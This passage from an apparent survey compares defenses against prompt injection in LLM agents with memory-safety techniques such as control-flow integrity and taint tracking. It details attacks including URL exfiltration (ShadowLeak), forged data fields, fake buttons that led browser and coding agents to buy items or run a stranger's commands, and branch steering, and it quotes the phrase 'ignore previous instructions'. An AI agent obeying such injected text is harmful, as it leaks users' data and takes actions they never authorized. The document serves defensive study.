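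Several of the designs above would not have helped. Progent checks tool calls, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that work through the text of an answer. IsolateGPT would have treated Copilot as a single app if Copilot had kept mail and files together. The NCSC's rule would have worked, because a model reading a stranger's email would have lost access to internal files. Willison's 2023 rules would also have worked, because they forbid a model that mixes untrusted text with private data from producing external links or images. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's prompt in some situations, which makes Copilot somewhat less useful.

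A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's inbox and open a URL containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might not have seen it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025.

### Whose privileges the exposed part has

The dual-model pattern is a real counterpart of privilege separation, because the controller denies tools to the quarantined model even when that model obeys the attacker completely. Tool limits enforced by a gateway and IsolateGPT's boundaries between apps are also real counterparts. Progent qualifies as long as the software refuses to expand permissions or someone carefully reviews each expansion. With automatic approval, a hijacked policy model can grant whatever permissions the attacker wants. The Rule of Two and the NCSC's rule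 can produce real counterparts, depending on how developers enforce them.

These defenses also share the main limit of privilege separation, that a captured component can misuse any permission it has, and this limit is much more serious for agents. OpenSSH gives the child a user's privileges only after the monitor has checked that user's password, so the person sending the data already has those privileges. Copilot, by contrast, read a stranger's email while it had the employee's privileges, which the stranger did not have.

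### When a task needs all three properties

When an agent needs private data, untrusted text and outside communication together, the usual solution is to ask the user for approval. Willison expected this to fail because people who see many approval dialogs learn to click "OK" without reading them. Meta also lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail, and admits that approval doesn't suit agents that run in the background. Showing fewer dialogs should help, and in Progent's tests only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

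Even an attentive user may not be able to judge the request. Someone who asks an assistant to look up Bob's address probably doesn't know it, so a dialog that shows the attacker's address instead gives them little reason to refuse.

Dividing the task would remove some of the risk. One session could read the notes without access to private data and return only an address and the title of a report. Software could check that the address has the right format and that the title is on a list of files the user is willing to share, then pass both to a new session that can open files and send email. The attacker's command would never reach the second session, but a false address would pass the format check. If Bob is an employee, software could catch the false address by comparing it with the company's directory. If he is a new client whose address appears only in the notes, there may be nothing to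 compare it with.

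## Control-flow integrity and plans fixed before untrusted text is read

Control-flow integrity limits what a program can do next by checking its jumps against a list made before the program runs. Several agent designs apply the same idea to tool calls. A model plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then blocks any step outside the plan.

### A list of permitted jumps

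*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced the defense. Before a program runs, a tool analyzes its machine code and builds a control-flow graph, a map of every jump the program can legitimately make. Most jumps always go to the same place and need no check. For others, such as returns from functions and calls through a pointer, the program looks up the destination while running. An overflow can change that destination, so the tool adds a check before each of these jumps.

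In the paper's example, a program sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It calls the same sorting function twice, each time with a pointer to a different comparison function. The checks work like this:

1. The tool writes an identifying number, say 17, at the start of both comparison functions.
2. Just before the sorting function calls whatever the pointer refers to, it checks that the destination starts with 17.
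3. If an attacker has replaced the pointer with the address of the library function system, the check doesn't find the number and the program stops.

Returns work the same way with other numbers. The comparison functions can return only to a place marked 23, and the sorting function only to a place marked 55.

Unlike canaries, these numbers don't have to be secret, so leaking one doesn't help the attacker. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory. The defense still works if the numbers appear nowhere else in the code, the program cannot modify its own code, and the processor does not run data. The last condition, non-executable memory, prevents an attacker from running injected code that begins with 17.

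The checks slowed a set of benchmark programs by 16% on average. Abadi and colleagues examined well-known exploits by hand and concluded that the defense would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions were attacks like the Nimda worm, which used a badly parsed web address to make a server launch a command shell.

Control-flow integrity assumes that the defender can work out the legitimate jumps before the program reads the attacker's input, and that the attacker cannot change the list of those jumps or skip the check against it.

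### Control-flow bending

A list of permitted jumps can be too permissive. In the sorting example, the sorting function may return to either of two places, both marked 55. During the first call, an attacker could overwrite the return address with the address that follows the second call. The check would pass, and the program would never sort the second list. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a protected copy of the return addresses, so each function returns to the call it came from. Abadi and colleagues built one, but some later versions of the defense left it out to make programs run faster.

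Ten years later, in *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues asked how much protection the best possible list would give. Their ideal list permits a jump only if some legitimate run of the program makes it. They know of no way to compute such a list, so real ones are looser. Even with the ideal list, and with the attacker limited to changing memory at a single moment, powerful attacks were possible on five of the six real programs they examined. Adding a shadow stack prevented attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the six.

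In control-flow bending, the attacker diverts the program using only permitted jumps. Carlini and colleagues showed that calls to the standard library can be enough to carry out any computation this way. They also warned against judging a list of permitted jumps by the share of possible destinations it removes. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, removing 99% leaves about 100,000 destinations, and a code-reuse attack needs only a handful.

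### Data-only attacks on programs

Control-flow integrity does not stop data-only attacks such as the isAdmin example. An attacker could also overwrite the name of a command in memory before the program runs it. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Shuo Chen and colleagues, 2005) showed that such attacks could compromise real server programs.

Carlini and colleagues call an attack data-only if the program runs the same sequence of instructions as in some legitimate run. Overwriting the name of the command qualifies, but flipping the isAdmin variable halfway through a request might not, because the program could start on an ordinary user's path and finish on an administrator's, which no legitimate run would do. Agents have equivalents of both the first attack, which supplies a wrong value, and the second, which selects a wrong branch.

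### Tool calls fixed in advance

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a pattern called plan-then-execute, which they consider a form of "control flow integrity". The model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, then carries them out. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then email John's address, with only the body of the email left blank. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can alter the body.

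The request about Bob leaves more unspecified, because the recipient and the file both depend on the notes. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a tool dependency graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow between two nodes means that one call needs the other's result. The planner marks values it doesn't have as unknown, and the model fills them in from earlier results as the software works through the graph. For this request, the graph would contain one call to read the notes, one to fetch a file with an unknown title, and one to email it to an unknown address.

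IPIGuard adds two mechanisms to the graph:

- **Extra reading.** While working, the model may add calls that only read information, such as opening a linked page. It may not add calls that change anything, such as sending money.
- **Fake calls.** If the user wants to pay a bill and an attacker also wants a payment, the attack needs no extra call, only a different recipient. The software therefore tells the model to put any instruction it finds in the data into a new call. It pretends to run that call, so that the model treats the instruction as dealt with and fills in the user's payment correctly.

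The table shows how much each part contributed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini under the benchmark's standard attack, which succeeded 27.2% of the time against an undefended agent.

| Version | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 52.6% | 3.2% |
| Graph and extra reading | 65.0% | 4.8% |
| Graph and fake calls | 51.6% | 0.3% |
| All three | 69.1% | 0.6% |

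The fixed graph provides most of the protection, and extra reading restores most of the lost usefulness. The full system took about twice as long as the undefended agent and used more than twice as many tokens.

Extra reading can leak data, though An and colleagues consider it safe and argue that visiting a website of the attacker's choice has no real impact. ShadowLeak stole data from an inbox by making an agent open a web address that contained the data. The fake calls are also less dependable than the graph, because the model has to recognize an instruction before setting it aside. A false address contains no instruction, so it would go straight into the email call. The tests used only static attacks, which probably makes the fake calls look more reliable than they are.

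### How CaMeL handles Bob's report

Debenedetti and colleagues, some of whom also built AgentDojo, introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines a fixed plan with the dual-model pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify it as "code-then-execute", because the planner model writes a computer program instead of a list. For Bob's report, the program could look like this:

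```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title   = quarantined_model("Find the report Bob wants", notes)
report  = read_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program. As in the dual-model pattern, the planner never sees the notes, and the quarantined model that reads them cannot call tools. The interpreter labels each value with its source and checks the labels against a set of policies before each tool call.

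In the command variant, the attacker's sentence cannot cause a second email, because the program sends only one. But the program has the same weakness as the dual-model pattern. If the quarantined model returns the wrong title and address, the program will send a confidential file to the attacker, and if the notes contain a false address, it will send Bob's report there. Both attacks change only values, like an attack that overwrites the name of a command in a C program.

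Only a policy on values can stop these attacks. The label shows that the address came from the notes, which an attacker can edit. A policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would block the false address, but it would also block Bob's real one, since that comes from the notes too. A better policy might accept only people who already have access to the report, which would block the attacker and let Bob through if he has access. If Bob is a new client, the software would still have to ask the user.

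Untrusted data can also affect a program without becoming one of its values. Suppose the program sends an email only if the notes mention a deadline. Even if the user supplies both the address and the text, anyone who edits the notes can decide whether the email goes out. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks this kind of influence, called an implicit flow.

Information can leak out in a similar way. If a program visits a website once for every overdue invoice in a private file, the site's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are overdue. This is a side channel because the program never sends the site anything from the file. Strict tracking can record that the visits depend on private data, but an outsider might still learn something from how long the program takes or whether it stops with an error.

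### Agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested CaMeL and other defenses against an attack that disguises untrusted data as trusted data. For example, an email tool gives the model the sender's address in one field and the body in another. The attacker writes a body that looks as if it contains the start of a second email, from Alice. The tool treats all of this as body text, but the model may process it as two emails and attribute the second to Alice.

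To define the attack, let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data (such as the sender field), *U* the untrusted data (such as the body), and *A* the attacker's text. The attacker can add *A* only to *U*. An ordinary injection succeeds if the model *f* acts as though *A* were part of the instructions:

*f*(*I*, *T*, *U*‖*A*) ≈ *f*(*I*‖*A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection succeeds if the model acts as though *A* were trusted data:

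*f*(*I*, *T*, *U*‖*A*) ≈ *f*(*I*, *T*‖*A*, *U*)

The forgery doesn't need to be exact. In JSON, a common data format, quotation marks separate the fields, and software normally puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a field so that programs don't misread it. GPT-5.2 accepted forged fields with these backslashes in 41.8% of cases, and forged fields with dollar signs instead of quotation marks in 38.8%. Deleting all such characters from untrusted text nearly eliminated the attack but also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless data from 84.8% to 67.9%, because web addresses and file paths need them.

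Choi and colleagues also successfully attacked several commercial agents. In a test shop, they posted a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same internal number as the real "Buy Now" button. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, tried to click "Read More" and bought the product instead. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command because a forged comment made it look like advice from the project's maintainer. Asking the user for approval didn't help, because Claude Code's dialog described the command as the maintainer's suggestion.

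The table shows how often 108 attacks of this kind succeeded on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no defense, so this test provides little evidence about CaMeL's protection against added steps. It does show the limit of a fixed plan, because CaMeL without policies kept to its program, but the forged records still caused the quarantined model to return wrong values.

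The result for normal policies is mostly due to a programming error. CaMeL's software dropped the label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, so the policies treated attackers' values as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the strict tracking.

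The fake-button attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each element on a page an unpredictable identifier. In separate tests, fake buttons with the wrong identifier never fooled any of the six models, while those with the right one succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases. Random identifiers are a closer counterpart of address randomization than random separators are, because the attacker needs the identifier to target a particular button. They don't protect a task such as adding up a list of transactions, where a fake entry changes the total whatever its identifier is.

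Choi and colleagues compare their attack with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which plants scripts in web pages. They do not cite Shuo Chen's paper on data attacks, although the titles are similar. Chen's attacks are a closer match in one respect, because Choi's attack makes the agent carry out the user's own task with false data, whereas SQL injection turns the attacker's text into a command. The false address in Bob's notes is simpler than Choi's attack because it doesn't imitate a trusted field.

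### Plans for computer-use agents

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner that cannot see the screen has to plan for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting and found that the plans became much larger.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
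| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each computer-use plan is fallbacks that never run. Before most actions, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second model call compares that description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch.

This works better than one might expect, given that the agent plans before reading any untrusted text. Of the 109 test tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, the version with a fixed plan solved 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. The five-attempt figure is an upper bound because it assumes that something can recognize which attempt succeeded. With a smaller vision model, the design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

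The branches create a new weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. This resembles flipping the isAdmin variable, because false data selects a legitimate branch of the program.

The researchers tried two ways of checking what the vision model reported. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed only some of the fake banners. Asking a second vision model also failed, because small changes to an advertisement's pixels could mislead both models.

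Bob's request would have the same weakness if it contained a condition. Suppose the user asked the assistant to send Bob the full report if the notes list him as a member of the project team, and a summary otherwise. The planner could write both branches in advance, but anyone who can edit the notes could choose which one runs.

### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. Branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan but no checks on values, so fixing the plan alone made almost no difference against this attack.

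In the COBRA defense, the planner states which sites, operations and values each branch may use before the agent sees any untrusted content. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor a source authorized by the plan has supplied, the software asks the user for it. The software checks outgoing web requests and tool calls rather than mouse clicks, because the same click could open a menu or confirm a bank transfer.

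COBRA reduced attack success on the benchmark to zero and retained 97% of the usefulness of the plain fixed-plan agent. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the software enforces its limits, and weaker evidence that the planner chose the right ones. The researchers also assumed that attackers know the design but cannot adapt to the particular plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues assumed that attackers can roughly predict the plan.

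The limits depend heavily on how well COBRA can identify an operation. On WASP, another team's benchmark, COBRA initially had information only about which sites the agent could contact. It blocked all five attacks that used other sites, but all 14 attacks within a permitted site succeeded. In one, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and the injection was meant to make the agent add an access key to a project on the same site. When Zingrillo and colleagues supplied descriptions of each site's operations, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. Most websites don't publish such descriptions, and the researchers doubt that all site owners will want to.

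Some values never appear in a request. A checkout request might list the items but not the total, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one. COBRA also does not inspect SMTP, the protocol that many mail programs use to send messages. If Bob's assistant used a desktop mail program, COBRA could not check the recipient when the assistant sent the report.

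Agents also complete fewer tasks when they plan blind. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a standard agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. A small vision model's completion rate rose from 23.5% to 36.8% with GPT-5 as its planner, but the improvement came from adding a much more capable model.

### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that shares its name with the memory defense but works very differently. A gateway screens each request before it reaches the model. It ranks the parts of the prompt, with system text first, then the developer's text, the user's text and retrieved documents. It then searches the lower-ranked parts for forbidden phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and for text that imitates a system message. The gateway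 blocks the request or removes the imitation.

The gateway intercepted all 100 attacks in the researchers' own test set, let through all 50 harmless requests, and added a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. But the set was small, and the sample attack printed in the paper contains the kind of phrase the gateway looks for. An attacker could use different words. A plain sentence in Bob's notes asking for a confidential file might not contain a forbidden phrase, and a false address wouldn't contain one either.

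Alam and colleagues accurately describe the connection with control-flow integrity as inspiration rather than a direct theoretical transfer. The gateway is a text filter. It has no list of permitted steps and doesn't check what the model does after reading the prompt, so it isn't a real counterpart of control-flow integrity.

### When the steps are known in advance

Plan-then-execute and CaMeL are real counterparts of control-flow integrity when the user's request determines the steps. The planner fixes the steps before any untrusted text is read, and ordinary software enforces them whatever the quarantined model returns. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents, Zingrillo and colleagues found that the plain fixed-plan design stopped all 51 injection attacks. IPIGuard is also a counterpart for calls that change something, but not for the extra reads it lets a model add during execution.

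A plan can be stricter than a C program's list of allowed jumps, because the plan covers a single request while the list has to permit every jump the program might need for any user. But a complete plan is harder to write. Abadi and colleagues' tool analyzes code that already exists, whereas a planner has to guess what websites and documents will contain. Foerster and colleagues found that weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens, and the agent then failed at the task.

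Data-only attacks are a more serious problem for fixed plans in agents than for control-flow integrity in programs. In C, an attacker needs a memory error to change a value the program trusts, but in Bob's case the software takes the recipient from a document the attacker can edit, even when it works correctly.

The premise fails if untrusted text reaches the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a fixed plan gives no protection against an injection in the user's own prompt. If the user pastes in text from an attacker's website, for example, the attacker can influence the plan itself.

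A fixed plan also fails when the agent has to read something to know the next step. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the list determines the actions. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests, but that means giving up the task. A planner could prepare a branch for every action the list might call for, but an attacker could then steer the agent into any of them. The more branches a plan has, the more it resembles the loose lists that Carlini and colleagues exploited.

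Coding agents often have this problem because they run a program, read the error message and decide what to repair. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *CARI* that an agent cannot just discard such messages, even when they come from a service that an attacker controls, because interpreting them is part of its job. A plan could include a step such as "run whatever command fixes the error", but this would permit almost anything. Writing a new plan after each message would keep the agent flexible, but the planner would be reading the attacker's text.

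## Taint tracking and data labels kept outside the model

Some agents, such as coding agents, cannot follow a fixed plan. Taint tracking lets an agent read and act in any order, while software outside the model records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every action. Researchers developed this method to protect programs with memory errors.

### A mark on every byte

Suh, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, designed a processor that keeps one extra bit for each register and each byte of memory. It works in three steps:

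1. The operating system sets the bit on all data from untrusted channels, such as the network.
2. When the program copies marked data or computes with it, the processor marks the result.
3. The processor interrupts the program if it is about to run marked bytes as instructions, jump to a marked address or write to one.

In Aleph One's stack overflow, copying the attacker's string over the return address copies its taint marks too, so the processor stops the program when the function tries to return. This also works against code-reuse attacks, because the address still comes from the input even though the code it points to does not.

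In simulations, the design stopped all 20 buffer overflow attacks in a test set, while the best tool in an earlier comparison had stopped half. The design raised no false alarms on Debian Linux or 20 benchmark programs and slowed programs by 1.1% on average.

Newsome and Song (2005) did the same in software in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*. Their tool needs no special processor, but it makes programs 1.5 to 40 times slower. It marks the result of arithmetic if any part of the inputs is marked. Adding a marked 5 to an unmarked 3 therefore gives a marked 8, while a copy of the 3 stays unmarked.

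For taint tracking to work, the system must mark everything an attacker could have written, the mark must follow the data wherever the data has a dangerous influence, and the program must not be able to skip the check.

### Influence through a branch

Data can influence a program without any copying or arithmetic. Newsome and Song give the example of a program that sets *y* to 0 if *x* is 0, and to 1 if *x* is 1. Afterwards *y* equals *x* but carries no mark, because its value came from a constant in the code.

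Neither system tracks this kind of influence. Suh and colleagues explain that if theirs did, a single branch on marked data would mark the program's whole state, and almost every later step would raise an alarm. They argue that ignoring branches is fairly safe because an attacker can rarely build a specific address through branches alone.

The choice leaves data-only attacks open. If an overflow flips the isAdmin variable, the program branches on marked data, which uncompromised programs also do all the time. Newsome and Song also considered checking the name of any program the protected software launches, but they turned this check off by default because the Apache web server legitimately takes part of that name from the address a visitor requests. Bob's email address poses the same problem because it is untrusted data that the task needs in a sensitive place.

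### Arm's memory tags

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension also attaches tags to memory, but uses them to catch invalid accesses. It gives each 16-byte block a four-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the unused upper bits of pointers to that block. The processor compares the two on each read or write. If an overflow runs into a neighboring block with a different tag, the processor can stop it. With only 16 possible tags, a random one matches by chance one time in 16.

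The extension ties pointers to the memory they are meant for, so it acts at an earlier stage than taint tracking. It does not separate code from data, though it is often described that way. Two buffers that both hold data normally have different tags, and a tag does not record whether its block holds instructions or who supplied the contents. The extension offers little against prompt injection, because the attacker's sentence in Bob's notes is where the software meant to put it.

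### Two labels for each piece of data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies taint tracking to agents. Every message, tool result and stored value has a label that records whether the data is trusted (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality).

When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. For Bob's report, suppose Bob already has access to the report and the attacker can both read and edit the notes.

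| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Meeting notes | Untrusted | User, Bob, attacker |
| Report | Trusted | User, Bob |
| Model's output after reading all three | Untrusted | User, Bob |

Written with ⊔ for the combining rule, T for trusted and U for untrusted, the last row is

(T, anyone) ⊔ (U, {user, Bob, attacker}) ⊔ (T, {user, Bob}) = (U, {user, Bob})

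Ordinary code then checks this label against a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy permits an action with consequences only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. It blocks the email here, whether the address is Bob's or the attacker's. The confidentiality policy permits the email only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the report can go to Bob but not to the attacker.

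The confidentiality policy looks like the better choice for this request, but it needs a reliable list of the report's readers that includes Bob's address. It would also block the report if Bob didn't have access yet, and people often ask for a file because they don't have access to it. And it doesn't prevent injection in general, because the command in the notes could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong file if he is allowed to read that file.

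### Why a model's output takes every label

A processor can track a taint label through an addition because the instruction specifies exactly which numbers to add. But a model's reply may depend on any part of its prompt, and no one can yet reliably determine which parts affected it. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the combined label of everything in the prompt.

When an agent reads a document, the text affects everything the model does afterward, as a branch on marked data does in a C program. Suh and colleagues could ignore branches because attackers seldom need them to take over a program. Prompt injection works through the document's influence on the model's decisions, so an agent's software has to account for that influence.

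As a result, one untrusted email can stop an agent from doing anything important for the rest of the session, even if the email is harmless. Researchers call this label creep. The table shows its effect on the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No policies | Policies on an ordinary agent | Policies with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
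| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

### Hiding untrusted text in variables

Like Willison's dual-model pattern, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner model by storing it in variables, which recovers some of the lost tasks. But it hides only the parts of a tool result whose labels are more restrictive than that of the prompt so far, and leaves trusted parts, such as a system-generated date, visible.

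The planner can then use a quarantined model to find Bob's address in the hidden notes, and pass the answer to the email tool without seeing it. The planner's decision to send an email remains trusted, but the address keeps its untrusted label. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that allows untrusted text in a message's body but not in its recipient field. This would block Bob's real address as well as the false one. A looser rule would let both through, as with CaMeL's value policies.

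Sometimes the planner needs to know what a document contains before it can choose a step. It can open a variable, but its prompt then takes on the variable's label. Or it can have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so a policy may treat it more leniently. But the attacker can still choose the answer, and so choose which branch the agent takes.

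On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text reduced this to 21, and adding the policies reduced it to zero. But the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so their labels could not miss an attack in the test. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its policies, but little evidence of how well a developer would label real data.

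Some of the remaining failures are due to the model. In the travel setting, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, and switching to OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%. Other failures are inherent in the policies. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent.

### Masking text that the next step does not need

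Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, try to limit label creep by guessing which parts of the conversation matter for the next step. If the user asks for tomorrow's weather after the assistant has read Bob's notes, the notes are probably irrelevant. The system works as follows:

1. A screener picks out the relevant passages. One version is a language model, and the other is a small network that examines where a model's attention goes.
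2. The software combines the labels of only those passages.
3. It masks everything in the conversation with a more restrictive label than the result.
4. The agent proposes its next tool call from what remains. If the label breaks the policy for that tool, the software asks the user to confirm.

The third step protects against mistakes by the screener. If the screener wrongly leaves out the notes, the software masks them so they cannot influence a call that counts as trusted, though the agent may then fail at the task. If the screener wrongly includes them, the user gets an unnecessary question. Because the screener reads untrusted text, an attacker might still manipulate it into causing more questions.

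The notes are relevant to Bob's request because they contain his address. The label is therefore untrusted, and the user has to approve an address they may not know.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The 2% loss of completed tasks that they highlight applies when the agent is under attack. Without attacks, the loss was 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. On Slack tasks, where agents often act on website text, completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively. The tests skipped every call that needed confirmation, so completion would be higher if a user approved the legitimate ones. On the banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the time and price.

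### Checking the value against its source

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid tracking labels through the model altogether. Their August 2026 design lets the agent read everything, then checks whether each sensitive value in a proposed tool call also appears in a source that the user has reason to trust. There are three kinds of trusted source:

- the user's request and account details
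- messages from a sender the user named, if the platform has verified the sender's identity
- protected records of the user's own actions, such as past payments

Before the task begins, a language model reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive field. For a payment, the rule might allow an account number from the user's records but not from a web page. Ordinary code then compares the values and requires a complete match, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not authorize evil.com.

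Rewording an injection can't change this decision, because the comparison uses only the value and the trusted texts. But the code doesn't check why the agent chose a value, so an injection could still steer the agent from one accepted recipient to another.

On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defense and 36.7% with ROPE, which reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. The completion rate was 6.7% with Progent and zero with CaMeL. In one task, the user wanted the agent to send SSH keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. A defense called PFI hid the address from the planner, which made one up and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the agent could read the real address and completed the task.

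In Bob's case, ROPE would reject both the real address and the false one. It treats an ordinary shared file as a single untrusted block, even if the user mentions it, because the platform does not record who wrote each line. If Bob had asked for the report in a verified email and the user had named him, ROPE could accept his address as the sender's.

One of the benchmark's tasks fails for the same reason. The user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions on the bill. The bill is the only source for the company's account number, so ROPE blocks the payment even though no attacker is involved.

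### Separate authority for each field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) describes a design that also checks tool calls field by field, but with a stricter rule about influence. Suppose an injection persuades an agent to call a file-editing tool. A check on the tool's name alone would pass that field because the name comes from the developer's list, but this design treats the field as untrusted because the choice came from the attacker.

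To prevent this, software can have an open-weight model write each protected field from a separate prompt containing only trusted text and values approved for that field. With a commercial model, one component reads the untrusted text and extracts facts, and another fills in the fields without seeing that text.

A value can move from untrusted text into a protected field only through what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, in which a small trusted program checks the value and approves it for one field. For example, a log from a failed software test may supply the path of a broken file, but not the value of a field that records a manager's approval. The system also requires permission for the call itself, which works only once and only for that exact action. An attacker therefore can't get the agent to repeat an approved payment or change its details afterwards.

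For Bob's report, a typed release could allow an address from the notes to be used only in the recipient field. The protection then depends entirely on the program that checks the address.

In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that lacked the required authority, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the 169 other episodes, 73 produced output that the software could not parse, 61 never received authorization for the change, and 35 received it but didn't solve the task. The result shows that the gate enforces its rules, but not whether the checking programs approve the right things, which he treats as a separate problem.

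### Adaptive attacks on defenses outside the model

The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke include none of the systems in this section. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers had tested such systems mostly with static attacks. Narisetty and colleagues compared the designs of seven systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS, but attacked only Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls without labeling its data.

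The researchers attacked the language model that updates Progent's policy, using a handwritten injection that presented the attacker's action as a routine step someone had already authorized. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| AgentDojo setting | No defense | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
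| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the milder wording, meant to fool the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace results can't be used to judge the defense, because the agent ignored the injections there even with no defense in place. Progent also reduced completed tasks under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds this kind of defense, though they describe their result as preliminary.

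Two months later, Ma and colleagues published a broader test using AutoDojo's automated attack, which several of them had helped write. DRIFT has a language model judge departures from an expected plan. On AgentDyn, the automated attack raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on one large Qwen model. Progent let through more than 12% of attacks on two of the three models tested, while the attack success rate against ROPE barely changed.

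These results suggest that an adaptive attacker gains most where a model still reads untrusted text and helps decide what to allow. But ROPE's designers ran the test themselves, and neither study included adaptive attacks on CaMeL, FIDES, RTBAS or Context-to-Execution Integrity.

### Failed enforcement, wrong labels and weak policies

An attack can get past one of these systems because the software loses a label, as CaMeL's did, or skips a check. Programmers can fix either failure like any other bug.

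Wrong labels are harder to rule out. RTBAS missed one AgentDojo attack because the injection was in text the user had written, which the researchers had labeled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Newsome and Song describe a news server that saved network data to a file and read it back later. A tracker that marks only network input would wrongly treat the file as trusted.

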